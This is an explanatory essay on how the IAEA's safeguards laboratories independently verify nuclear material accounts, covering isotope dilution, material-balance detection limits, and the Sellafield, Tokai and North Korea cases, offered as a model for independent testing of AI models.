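# The IAEA's safeguards laboratories as a model for independent testing of AI

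## Why an inspectorate measures for itself

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian programmes into weapons programmes. Its Statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, entered into force in July 1957 and gave the agency both tasks. The agency has more than 180 member states, each with one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. A smaller Board of Governors supervises the agency's work and decides what to do when inspectors find a problem.

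The IAEA uses safeguards to verify that states keep nuclear material and facilities in peaceful use. Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had an agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency's totals for 2025 were nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

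### What a state signs

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a template that the IAEA issued as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state that signs one accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or anywhere else under its control. It must keep accounts of what each plant receives, produces, ships, loses and holds in stock, and of how precise the measurements behind those figures are. It must report those accounts to the IAEA, supply information on the design of its plants, and make sure that inspectors can do their work. The agreement does not cover mining or ore processing. A state may withdraw material for a military use that its commitments do not prohibit, if it informs the agency and makes no explosives with the material.

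IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

The state first makes a declaration, and inspectors then visit its plants to check it. In 1989 the IAEA said that inspectors verify the stock of material and changes to it, the flow of material, and the measurement system of the operator (the company or body that runs the plant). Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Analysts at headquarters compare the declarations with the inspectors' results, satellite images and trade data, and the agency bases its conclusion about the state on that comparison.

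The operator's measurement system is on the list because false measurements can hide missing plutonium. Suppose a plant takes in 800 kg of plutonium a year and the operator understates the intake by 1%. The operator records 792 kg, ships 792 kg, and has 8 kg left over. The records balance, so an inspector who only read them would find nothing wrong. A measurement that the operator neither makes nor controls can expose the understatement if it is precise enough.

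The IAEA's template requires verification to include "independent measurements and observations". It also requires the agency to make full use of the state's own accounts and avoid duplicating them unnecessarily, so the state measures everything and inspectors audit it by remeasuring a part. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for thirteen states, because they still have an old form of protocol, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that suspends the agency's right to verify.

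### Missing material and hidden material

Remeasuring what a state has declared can show whether the declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. The IAEA learned the importance of completeness from its failure in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA later wrote that the discovery of this programme and subsequent events in North Korea showed that verification must also look for undeclared material and activities. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board asked the Director General to verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations (IAEA, 2013). In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force.

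To check declared material, inspectors take a small sample, and a laboratory consumes part of it to measure how much uranium or plutonium the material contains and which isotopes are present. This is called destructive analysis. To look for undeclared work, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and a laboratory examines the particles collected. This is called environmental sampling, or swipe sampling.

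The laboratory can compare its measurement of a nuclear material sample with the operator's own figure, and a difference larger than the measurement error needs an explanation. A swipe sample has no such figure to compare with. If the laboratory finds a particle on it that the declared work could not have produced, the state needs to explain it, but the particle alone may not show where it came from or when it arrived. A clean swipe is evidence only about the surface that the inspector wiped.

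The IAEA draws separate conclusions about a state's declared nuclear material and about all of its nuclear material. According to the agency's summary, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in 2024. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, so the wider legal rights under an additional protocol are not enough by themselves to support the wider conclusion.

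### Six steps from plant to finding

The agency reaches a public finding about a plant in six steps. It chooses what to sample, takes the sample, transports it, measures it, interprets the result and publishes. Someone outside the agency takes part in almost every step.

The IAEA mostly decides for itself where to take samples. It has only about 1,000 a year for the whole world, so the choice matters a great deal. Its analysts work out the routes by which a given state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take; two years or less counts as near term, five or more as long term. Short routes and the most sensitive material get more frequent and more intensive checks. Random sampling also helps, since an operator who does not know which batch the inspectors will pick cannot prepare it. But the agency starts from information that the state has largely supplied. Under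 the template safeguards agreement, it may require only the minimum information it needs for its task, and it agrees the practical arrangements for fieldwork with the state in advance. Experts from 13 states, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission also helped the agency define the model of a hidden plant that it uses to estimate how long each route would take.

A state has the most control when inspectors come to take the sample. The Statute grants them access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material it covers, but the template also requires the state to consent to the inspectors the agency designates. A state can object to an inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. Access can also stop altogether, which leaves the laboratories with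 nothing from that state to analyse. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the agency had halted all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and had since managed only a routine inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA 2026).

When a sample is transported, the chain of custody is the record used to establish that the sample reaching the laboratory is the one the inspector took, unaltered. The IAEA arranges the logistics and uses performance indicators to track each stage from collection to analysis, partly to catch delays. Some samples can be measured without being shipped. At enrichment plants, which raise the share of the fissile isotope in uranium, inspectors can measure samples on site with a method named COMPUCEA. At Rokkasho, in Japan, the agency jointly operates an on-site laboratory. Measuring on site saves time and removes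 a step at which a sample could be lost, but it also means that the work takes place on the inspected party's premises.

The IAEA does its own measuring at its Safeguards Analytical Laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, which has one part for nuclear material and another for environmental samples. The Statute allows the agency to set up its own facilities where those on offer are inadequate or "available only on terms it deems unsatisfactory". The agency was also to establish control laboratories, among other facilities, for any material that members deposited with it. Its Network of Analytical Laboratories has 26 qualified laboratories across 13 states and the European Commission, and the agency runs regular comparison exercises to check the quality of their results. The IAEA analyses nearly all nuclear material samples itself but has capacity for no more than a fifth of the environmental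 ones. It therefore relies most on government-run laboratories for the samples it uses to look for what a government may have hidden.

Interpreting measurements of declared material is largely a matter of statistics. The agency's staff evaluate a material balance for every plant that handles material in bulk and has more than one significant quantity in stock or passing through. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a physical count. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", which the agency must state together with its limits of accuracy. Because of measurement error, the difference is rarely exactly zero, and somebody has to judge when it is too large for error to explain. Interpreting swipe results takes more judgement. IAEA staff make both kinds of judgement, and under the Statute they may not "seek or receive instructions"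 from anyone outside the agency.

Governments regain a say over what is published. Under the template, the IAEA may not publish or pass on what it learns in a state, except for what its Board and the responsible staff need to know. It may publish even summary figures only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, and its members must include the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If the Board finds non-compliance, it reports this to all IAEA member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

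The Board may go to the Security Council without establishing that a diversion took place. It need only find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been none. A state that keeps inspectors out therefore cannot count on the lack of samples to protect it. The Board still makes such referrals, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) covers the case of Iran.

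### Independence and capture

Anyone who calls a finding independent has to say which step is independent, and of whom. A step is independent of a party if that party does not carry it out and cannot block it or dictate its terms. When IAEA chemists at Seibersdorf analyse a sample from a plant that people could enter only after the state had approved them as inspectors, the measurement is independent of the state but the sampling is not. When inspectors collect a swipe sample freely and a national laboratory analyses it, the agency controls the sampling but depends on another government for the measurement.

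A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, through money, staff, information or access. The IAEA's rules close some of these channels better than others. Operators do not pay the agency for inspecting them. Member states fund it through assessed shares, and when inspectors ask a member state for additional measuring or sampling, the agency bears the cost. But the agency still depends on governments for its money. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary reposted by nuclear-news, puts the combined share of the United States and China at 45% of the annual budget and describes both as increasingly late with their payments. In June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi warned that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. Late payments may leave inspectors with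 less money for all their work, even if the government paying late has no opinion on any particular finding.

People who study AI governance have taken an interest in this system because outside testing of AI lacks many of its features. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, normally keep the model weights to themselves. These are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Outsiders who want to do an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, mostly depend on access that the developer grants. The developer can then decide which version they see, for how long and with what tools, and sometimes what they may publish. The outsiders' measurements may still be careful and honest, but testers who need to be invited back have a reason to avoid offending the developer, which can lead to capture even if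 nobody acts in bad faith.

An international agency that tested AI models on its own computers, with its own staff, would be the counterpart of the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf. How useful it would be depends on what those laboratories have achieved. To judge that, we need to know whether, in actual cases, the conclusion changed because inspectors could measure for themselves, or whether the outcome depended on a step that somebody else controlled.

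## The Seibersdorf laboratory and the check on an operator's accounts

### From a hotel basement to a safeguards laboratory

The commission that prepared the IAEA's founding in 1957 expected the agency to contract out all its laboratory work at first, but thought it should eventually do some of the work in its own facilities. The General Conference agreed in 1958 and recommended five functions for a laboratory, one of which covered measurement and analysis for safeguards. According to the IAEA's 1959 article *International Atomic Laboratory*, the other functions included preparing radioactive standards, calibrating instruments and helping member states that lacked the equipment.

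The agency opened its first laboratories in 1959 in the basement of its headquarters, then in the former Grand Hotel in Vienna. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Laboratories*, a brochure by Krippl from around 2000, describes a handful of scientists with a small physics and chemistry laboratory and an electronics workshop. In 1962 they moved to the IAEA's first purpose-built laboratory at Seibersdorf, a village about 35 km south-east of the city, where Austria had offered a site beside its own research reactor. The United States gave $600,000, which covered most of the cost the IAEA had estimated, $400,000 for construction and up to $300,000 for equipment.

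Safeguards were a small part of the work there for more than a decade. As the nuclear industry grew and inspectors took more samples, laboratories in several member states began to analyse some of them. The IAEA then arranged for a laboratory only for safeguards analysis, and in July 1973 it agreed to lease the building from the Austrian research society for atomic energy, SGAE. Clark and Cook described the laboratory in *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory* in December 1975, when builders had just finished it. It was a new wing of the Austrian research centre, with a little over 500 square metres of usable space and a planned team of about 15 scientists. The IAEA designed it for a maximum of about 2,000 samples a year.

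The IAEA had leased the laboratory but still needed Austrian approval to operate it fully. Because staff would handle gram amounts of plutonium, the Austrian authorities required the strictest class of radioactive laboratory, type A. The plutonium rooms had windows of fire-resistant wired glass. Chemists worked through gloves fixed into sealed boxes, and the ventilation could keep plutonium inside the boxes even if four gloves failed at once. Two years later the laboratory still had only a limited type B licence. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Analytical Laboratory* explained in 1977 that full operation had to wait for a further agreement with the Austrian government on how the agency and SGAE would cooperate on safety. By then the laboratory could do nearly all the work expected of it, but the host state had shown that it could delay the rest.

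Some of Seibersdorf's best equipment also came from a government. In November 1976 the laboratory began using two mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by weight and count them to show how much of each isotope a sample contains. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had designed one of them specially for the IAEA. It was slightly less precise than the other but about 100 times more sensitive, and it worked best with 10 to 50 billionths of a gram of material.

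That sensitivity made it easier to ship samples of spent fuel, which is too radioactive to travel without heavy shielding. Oak Ridge proposed that inspectors soak tiny resin beads in the dissolved fuel at the plant. The beads absorb uranium and plutonium but leave behind the fission products, which emit most of the radiation. Inspectors could then send the beads to Austria in light packaging. Using a member state's equipment need not make the results less independent, because chemists can test an instrument against reference materials of known composition. But it does leave the laboratory reliant on outsiders for technology that few others can supply.

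The IAEA has since moved safeguards analysis into new buildings at Seibersdorf but still uses the same basic technique. A photograph in Reuters' *IAEA labs do the meticulous, unsung work behind nuclear inspections* (2018) shows a scientist there filling a modern mass spectrometer with liquid nitrogen.

### One sample of dissolved spent fuel

The simplest samples for destructive analysis are uranium and plutonium that have not been in a reactor. Inspectors send a few grams of powder or a fuel pellet. To find the uranium content, a chemist can dissolve part of the sample and add a reagent until it has reacted with all the uranium. The amount of reagent used gives the amount of uranium. By the 1970s chemists had refined this method to an accuracy of about 0.01%. With such samples, the larger worry is whether a few grams represent the whole batch.

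Dissolved spent fuel is harder to sample and measure. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Before the separation, the solution goes into an accountability tank, where the operator measures how much plutonium has entered the plant. An operator could understate this figure to hide a diversion.

The operator supplies the sample from the tank. In 1977 the IAEA wrote that where no suitable portable method existed, an inspector "can only witness" the operator's measurement of volume or mass and obtain a representative sample for the laboratory. The sample is intensely radioactive, so plant staff dilute it 200 to 500 times while the inspector watches. The portion for Seibersdorf is one to three millilitres and contains about 1 mg of uranium and 10 to 20 micrograms of plutonium.

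Ordinary chemistry cannot measure so little plutonium accurately, so the laboratory uses isotope dilution. Suppose a jar holds an unknown number of white beans. Someone adds 100 red beans, shakes the jar and takes out a handful. If the handful has three white beans for every red one, the jar held about 300 white beans. Apart from chance variation, the result does not depend on the size of the handful or on whether some of the mixture was spilled.

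To measure the plutonium in a sample, the Seibersdorf laboratory uses a "spike", a known amount of an isotope that is rare in the sample, such as plutonium-242 or plutonium-244. The laboratory prepares the spikes and sends them to the plant, where the diluted sample and the spike normally go into the same container. Inspectors also send a second portion without a spike, so that analysts can measure and subtract any plutonium-242 the spent fuel may already contain.

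Suppose the spike is 5 micrograms and the diluted portion is 2 millilitres. At Seibersdorf, chemists purify the plutonium and put it in the mass spectrometer, which counts two atoms of the sample's plutonium for every atom of spike. The portion therefore contained 10 micrograms of plutonium, or 5 micrograms per millilitre, ignoring a small correction for the different weights of the isotopes. If plant staff diluted the solution 400-fold, the original contained 2,000 micrograms per millilitre, or 2 grams per litre. If the tank held 4,000 litres, it contained 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity.

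Once the spike has mixed with the sample, chemists could lose half of the mixture during purification without changing the ratio between the isotopes. Small errors made before mixing, however, carry straight through to the result. If staff diluted the solution 404-fold but recorded 400-fold, the laboratory's result would be 1% too low, however well its instruments worked. If they understated the tank's volume by 1%, the calculated amount of plutonium would also be 1% too low, and no test of the vial could reveal the error.

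The IAEA chooses the spike, runs the instrument and calculates the concentration, so its measurement is independent. The sampling still depends on the operator, who owns the tank, draws the liquid and knows the pipework. The inspector's presence makes tampering harder, but if the operator had arranged for a slightly weakened solution to reach the sampling point, an inspector who watched every later step correctly would see nothing unusual.

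The laboratory can also help check the volume. Krippl mentions that its chemists measure elements such as lutetium and erbium to verify the calibration of tanks. This uses the same principle on a larger scale. If a known mass of lutetium dissolves evenly in a tank, its concentration shows how much liquid the tank holds. Inspectors still need the operator's cooperation to add the lutetium.

### Comparing the two results

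The operator analyses the same solution in its own laboratory and declares the result. Clark and Cook called comparing the operator's figure with the network's a "paired comparison" and expected it to be the basic method of evaluation. The IAEA codes its samples so that analysts at Seibersdorf do not know which plant they came from. The analysts report to the Department of Safeguards, where other staff compare their results with the operator's. The chemist who measures the plutonium therefore has no target to match and no reason to favour a particular country. When the brochure was written, the laboratory aimed to report within 60 days of receiving a sample.

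Two honest laboratories will rarely get the same number, so the IAEA needs to know how much disagreement is normal. It judges this against its International Target Values, which give the measurement uncertainty that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions for each method and material. A group of European specialists drew up the earliest list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its first international edition in 1993. The current edition is *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

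To set values for acceptable measurement error, the IAEA starts from its own database, which pairs more than 30 years of verification measurements with what states declared. Its staff estimate the errors from the differences, and experts from safeguards authorities, laboratories and nuclear plants then agree on the final values. The people whose measurements the IAEA checks thus help to decide how much error is acceptable, which could lead to lenient values. This risk is limited because the process starts from actual inspection data and the values are goals for laboratories, not legal limits that an operator could invoke.

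The Target Values divide each uncertainty into a random part and a systematic part. A random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging many results reduces it. A systematic error shifts every result in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it. For example, a badly calibrated balance may read 0.2% too low for every one of a thousand samples.

For measuring plutonium by isotope dilution in diluted samples, the 2022 values are 0.2% random error and 0.2% systematic error under good working conditions. If the operator's laboratory and the IAEA's both achieve this, the error on the difference between a single pair of results is about 0.4%, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the operator understates the plutonium concentration by 1%, the gap is two and a half times the combined error, which is suspicious but sometimes happens by chance. After 25 pairs,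 the random errors have mostly averaged out, and the same 1% gap is about three and a half times the remaining error, which is difficult to dismiss as chance.

An operator who understates the concentration by only 0.3% is much less likely to be caught, because the gap is about the size of the two laboratories' systematic errors and further samples barely improve the inspectors' chances of detecting it. At a plant that takes in 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 0.3% is 24 kg, or three significant quantities. This calculation assumes that the systematic errors stay constant all year, and recalibration would give inspectors more information. An operator would also have to guess whether the IAEA's error was high or low.

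When a gap is too large, the IAEA asks the state to clarify it. A more accurate measurement can sometimes settle the matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes isotope dilution as the method that resolves discrepancies between an operator's declaration and the results of an on-site laboratory for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The method can reach an uncertainty of about 0.1% there. However, the comparison tests only the two laboratories, whose results would still agree if the operator gave both a weakened sample.

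### How much plutonium can go missing

A single sample tests one figure in the operator's accounts. Inspectors test the figures together in the material balance, usually once a year:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 350 kg. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg, more than one significant quantity. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how accurately the plant measured the first four amounts.

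If the combined measurement error is 0.3% of the plutonium that passes through, the standard deviation of the balance is 24 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the balance will be more than 24 kg from zero in about one year out of three, so a result of 10 kg is unremarkable.

Inspectors need a threshold above which they treat the result as an alarm. With a threshold of 39.5 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations, an honest plant has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. If someone removes 39.5 kg, the chance of an alarm is only 50%, because measurement error is as likely to push the result down as up. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 39.5 kg larger, or about 79 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

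Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the general formula: the detectable loss is 3.29 times the relative error times the plant's throughput. For the same 8,000 kg plant, it gives these results:

| Measurement error | Standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities |
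| 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg, about 10 significant quantities |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 7.9 kg, about 1 significant quantity |

Smaller losses still carry some risk for the thief, because the chance of an alarm rises gradually with the amount taken. But at an error of 0.3%, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 10% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

Specialists disagree about which row describes a real plant. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller used an error of 1% to estimate that an 800-tonne reprocessing plant could lose 246 kg of plutonium a year before inspectors could be 95% sure of noticing. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman used the same figure in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014), noting that the IAEA still used 1% for reprocessing plants in 2001. The IAEA has since acknowledged that its standards for a whole balance have not changed since the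 1970s and reflect what plants could achieve several decades ago. Estimates that use 1% may therefore be too pessimistic about modern plants.

The Target Values allow a rough check. For the plutonium entering a new plant, the systematic errors are about 0.2% for sampling, 0.2% for isotope dilution and 0.1% for the volume of the tank. Combined in quadrature, they come to 0.3%. If each tank holds 8 kg, the plant fills 1,000 tanks a year, and the random errors mostly cancel, leaving less than 1 kg over the year. The systematic errors do not cancel, so they come to 0.3% of the year's 8,000 kg, or 24 kg.

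This covers only the plutonium that enters the plant. Errors in measuring the product, the waste and the plutonium still in the pipes add to the uncertainty. For instance, a 0.15% systematic error in analysing the plutonium product raises the standard deviation to about 27 kg and the detectable loss to 88 kg. So 0.3% for the whole balance is optimistic even for a well-run modern plant.

A better laboratory alone cannot remove this limit. Even if Seibersdorf measured plutonium with no error, the sampling and volume errors would still come to more than 0.2%, or about 18 kg a year. An annual balance could reliably reveal the loss of a single significant quantity only if the errors in every important measurement, including those the operator makes on its own equipment, were ten times smaller.

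Inspectors could instead accept more false alarms, but the gain would be modest. Lyman argued that the old 5% limit was too cautious for a world worried about nuclear terrorism, and that people had learned to tolerate false alarms at airports. The argument has some force, because missing a bomb's worth of plutonium is far worse than investigating a false alarm. However, lowering the threshold in the example from 39.5 kg to 24 kg would triple the false alarm rate to about 16% and cut the detectable loss only from 79 kg to about 63 kg. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent alarms interrupt production and may lead operators to ignore them or switch the system off.

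Closing the balance more often helps much more against a sudden theft. If the plant runs for 50 weeks, about 160 kg passes through each week, and an error of 0.3% is about half a kilogram. Leaving aside the errors in measuring the stock, a weekly balance could easily reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. But stopping a large plant to clean it out and count everything takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium inside running equipment with instruments less accurate than a laboratory's.

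Weekly balances also miss slow diversion. Someone who removes 160 grams a week takes 8 kg in a year, and each week's loss is well within the error. Adding up the weeks does not help much, because the systematic errors add up too. A study held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reached a similar result. It found that a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could meet the detection goals if its designers included the right features, but very large plants, handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year, would need additional capability.

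The IAEA once had a standard that allowed for these limits by accepting a detectable loss larger than one significant quantity at plants where the normal goal was out of reach. Lyman found that the agency had dropped this standard by 1991. Some people saw the change as a sign of stricter safeguards, but he suspected that it hid how weak the accounting was. The physical limit remained either way, so inspectors combine the balance with seals and cameras, which can show that someone has opened a tank or moved fuel. Kuperman and colleagues note, however, that these cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant.

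### When the accounts did not balance

A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in Britain, was an unplanned test of material accounting. A feed pipe to one of the accountability tanks failed, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium escaped into the plant. Lyman recounts that nobody noticed for eight months. The first sign came in March 2005, when the operator's safeguards department found too large a difference between the plutonium that customers had supposedly sent and the amount the plant had measured. The operator confirmed the leak a month later.

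Several of the safety instruments had failed, so the accounts were more useful than the equipment meant to detect leaks. But 190 kg of plutonium is more than 23 significant quantities, and the goal is to detect the loss of one within a month. Euratom's inspectors, who were responsible for safeguards at the plant, also had access to its data. In 2001 the operator and Euratom officials had described a near-real-time accounting system there as fully operational. After the leak, the operator wrote that its accounts were never meant to track material so closely.

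The comparison that exposed the leak is between the amount of plutonium a reactor operator calculates its spent fuel should contain and the amount the reprocessing plant measures when the fuel arrives. It might also reveal a weakened sample, because the reactor operator's figure does not depend on anything in the accountability tank. The comparison is much less precise than isotope dilution. At the reprocessing plant in Tokai, Japan, the difference between the two figures had reached 206 kg by January 2003, nearly 3% of all the plutonium estimated to have passed through since 1977. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

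A dispute at a neighbouring plant, which made reactor fuel from plutonium, was about access. Plutonium powder had been sticking to the inside of the sealed glove boxes since the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, had worked with American specialists on a system for measuring the powder through the walls, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the system could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

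The IAEA asked PNC to cut the glove boxes open, take out the powder and let chemists measure it by destructive analysis. PNC refused. The dispute remained unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute, a private organisation in Washington, made it public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and replace the equipment, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg. The IAEA had run a laboratory for plutonium samples since the 1970s, but its inspectors could not open the boxes themselves.

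## North Korea, 1992: samples that contradicted a declaration

Plutonium left inside glove boxes also helped the IAEA show that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report, which had to list all the nuclear material that the agency would check.

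### The declaration and the samples

The report included a nearly completed reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, 180 metres long and six storeys high, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean officials said staff had used it for a single campaign, in the spring of 1990, to separate a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. The rods came from a nearby reactor that North Korea rated at 5 megawatts of electricity.

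*A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (Brookings, 2004), by former US officials, puts the plutonium North Korea declared at 90 grams. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) gives about 100 grams, but its more detailed figures are consistent with 90. The rods reportedly contained about 130 grams, of which North Korea recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment. The recovered amount is roughly 1% of a significant quantity. North Korean officials also said that their scientists had separated a few grams in the 1970s from fuel irradiated in a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

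Inspections began in May 1992. Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium, of material caught in the equipment and of several kinds of waste. The plant's staff were willing to help but had no proper way to sample the most radioactive waste, so they improvised. North Korean officials later told the IAEA that some of the staff had received excessive doses of radiation. Inspectors also wiped the insides of the glove boxes at the end of the process, where staff had handled freshly purified plutonium.

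North Korea did not have to allow the swipes. The IAEA had only just gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq and had not had time to tell member states how much swipes could reveal. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by IAEA staff, one of them says of the North Koreans, "They didn't know what we could learn." Surprise therefore explains part of the result. A government that knows what swipes can reveal has a reason to clean the boxes first or keep inspectors away from them.

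### Dating plutonium by its americium

In a reactor, some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium, mostly plutonium-239 with small amounts of heavier isotopes. One of these, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Because americium is a different element, chemists can remove almost all of it when they purify plutonium, and it then builds up again at a known rate.

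About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year. An analyst who counts the atoms of both isotopes can work out how long ago someone last purified the plutonium:

Age in years = 14 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

For samples that a laboratory measured in mid-1992, the ratio would be:

| Last purified | Americium-241 atoms for every 100 plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 5 |
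| Mid-1990 | 10 |
| Mid-1989 | 16 |

The result does not depend on how much dust the cloth picks up, because both isotopes are in the same dust. But the laboratory needs sensitive instruments. Based on the composition Albright reports, plutonium-241 made up at most about a quarter of 1% of the North Korean plutonium, so after a year the americium would be no more than about one part in 8,000.

If North Korea had purified all its plutonium in one campaign in 1990, every swipe should have given about the same date. According to Albright, the IAEA's results suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. In a published briefing to the Security Council in April 1993, IAEA Director General Hans Blix said only that there should have been "several such operations" (IAEA 1993).

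The number of dates is more reliable than the dates themselves. If equal amounts of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 mixed on a surface, the mixture would appear to date from 1990. If chemists failed to remove all the americium, the plutonium would look older than it was. But neither effect can make plutonium from 1990 appear to date from 1991, which would require someone to purify it again.

Purifying the same 90 grams again would have restarted the buildup of americium without adding any plutonium. The americium could therefore show that North Korea had described its work incorrectly, but other evidence was needed to show that it had more plutonium than it declared.

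### Plutonium and waste that did not match

That evidence came from plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing hardly changes the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, so if the declared plutonium and waste came from the same fuel rods, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same proportions as the declared plutonium.

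The IAEA found that the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and in the glove boxes differed from the share in the separated plutonium. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more. The mismatch suggested that inspectors had not seen the plutonium that matched the declared waste or the waste that matched the declared plutonium.

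The agency also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed. More irradiation produces more plutonium per tonne of fuel, so this too suggested that North Korea had declared too little plutonium.

North Korea denied that it had separated any more plutonium. It said that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, which would explain why the isotopes differed. It also said that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor, where control rods had reduced the power on one side. Both explanations were physically possible, but North Korea supplied few operating records to support them.

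Some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but the explanations could not account for the glove box measurements. The 1975 experiment is an unlikely source of the plutonium in the glove boxes because, according to the IAEA, construction of the plant started only around 1987.

The agency was firmer in public than some of its findings justified. According to the Brookings account, an IAEA official said the agency had chosen to "express certainty" because North Korea could use any concession on a minor point to argue that the agency was wrong about the rest. That was a risky way to present scientific evidence, but it did not change the main conclusion, which rested on several inconsistencies that remained after months of discussion.

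### Whose laboratories did the work

Albright writes that the Seibersdorf laboratory analysed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States, but he does not say which laboratory measured which samples. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), its formal account of the case, presents the results as the agency's own findings and names no laboratory. These accounts do not show how much of the work the American laboratories did.

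The IAEA probably relied on its partners most for the swipes, because it had not yet built its own clean laboratory to analyze them. It was in a stronger position on the comparison between product and waste, because Seibersdorf had measured plutonium isotopes since the 1970s and could check the result even if another laboratory had obtained it first.

North Korea's complaints also suggest that the dispute was not mainly about where the measurements came from. When it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, it accused the United States of fabricating the "intelligence information" behind the IAEA's demands, but it did not accuse any laboratory of falsifying a result. The agency relied much more clearly on American satellite photographs, which it used to decide where to look next.

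### The request for a special inspection

The IAEA needed to find the missing waste to learn how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. A country can easily hide the plutonium, but it needs large tanks or buildings for the waste.

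In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited two places at Yongbyon under North Korea's invitation to see any site. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other, a building about 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant, appeared to have a single storey and contained military equipment. The officials had no instruments that could have detected a basement.

The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs from earlier years. They showed that the building had a lower storey, which workers had since hidden by piling earth against the walls, and that there had been trenches between the building and the plant, possibly for pipes. A second site had the same pattern of round and square holes as waste stores that came with Soviet research reactors elsewhere, including one in Iraq. Later photographs showed it covered with earth and planted with trees. CIA analysts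 had opposed releasing the pictures until their director, Robert Gates, authorised it.

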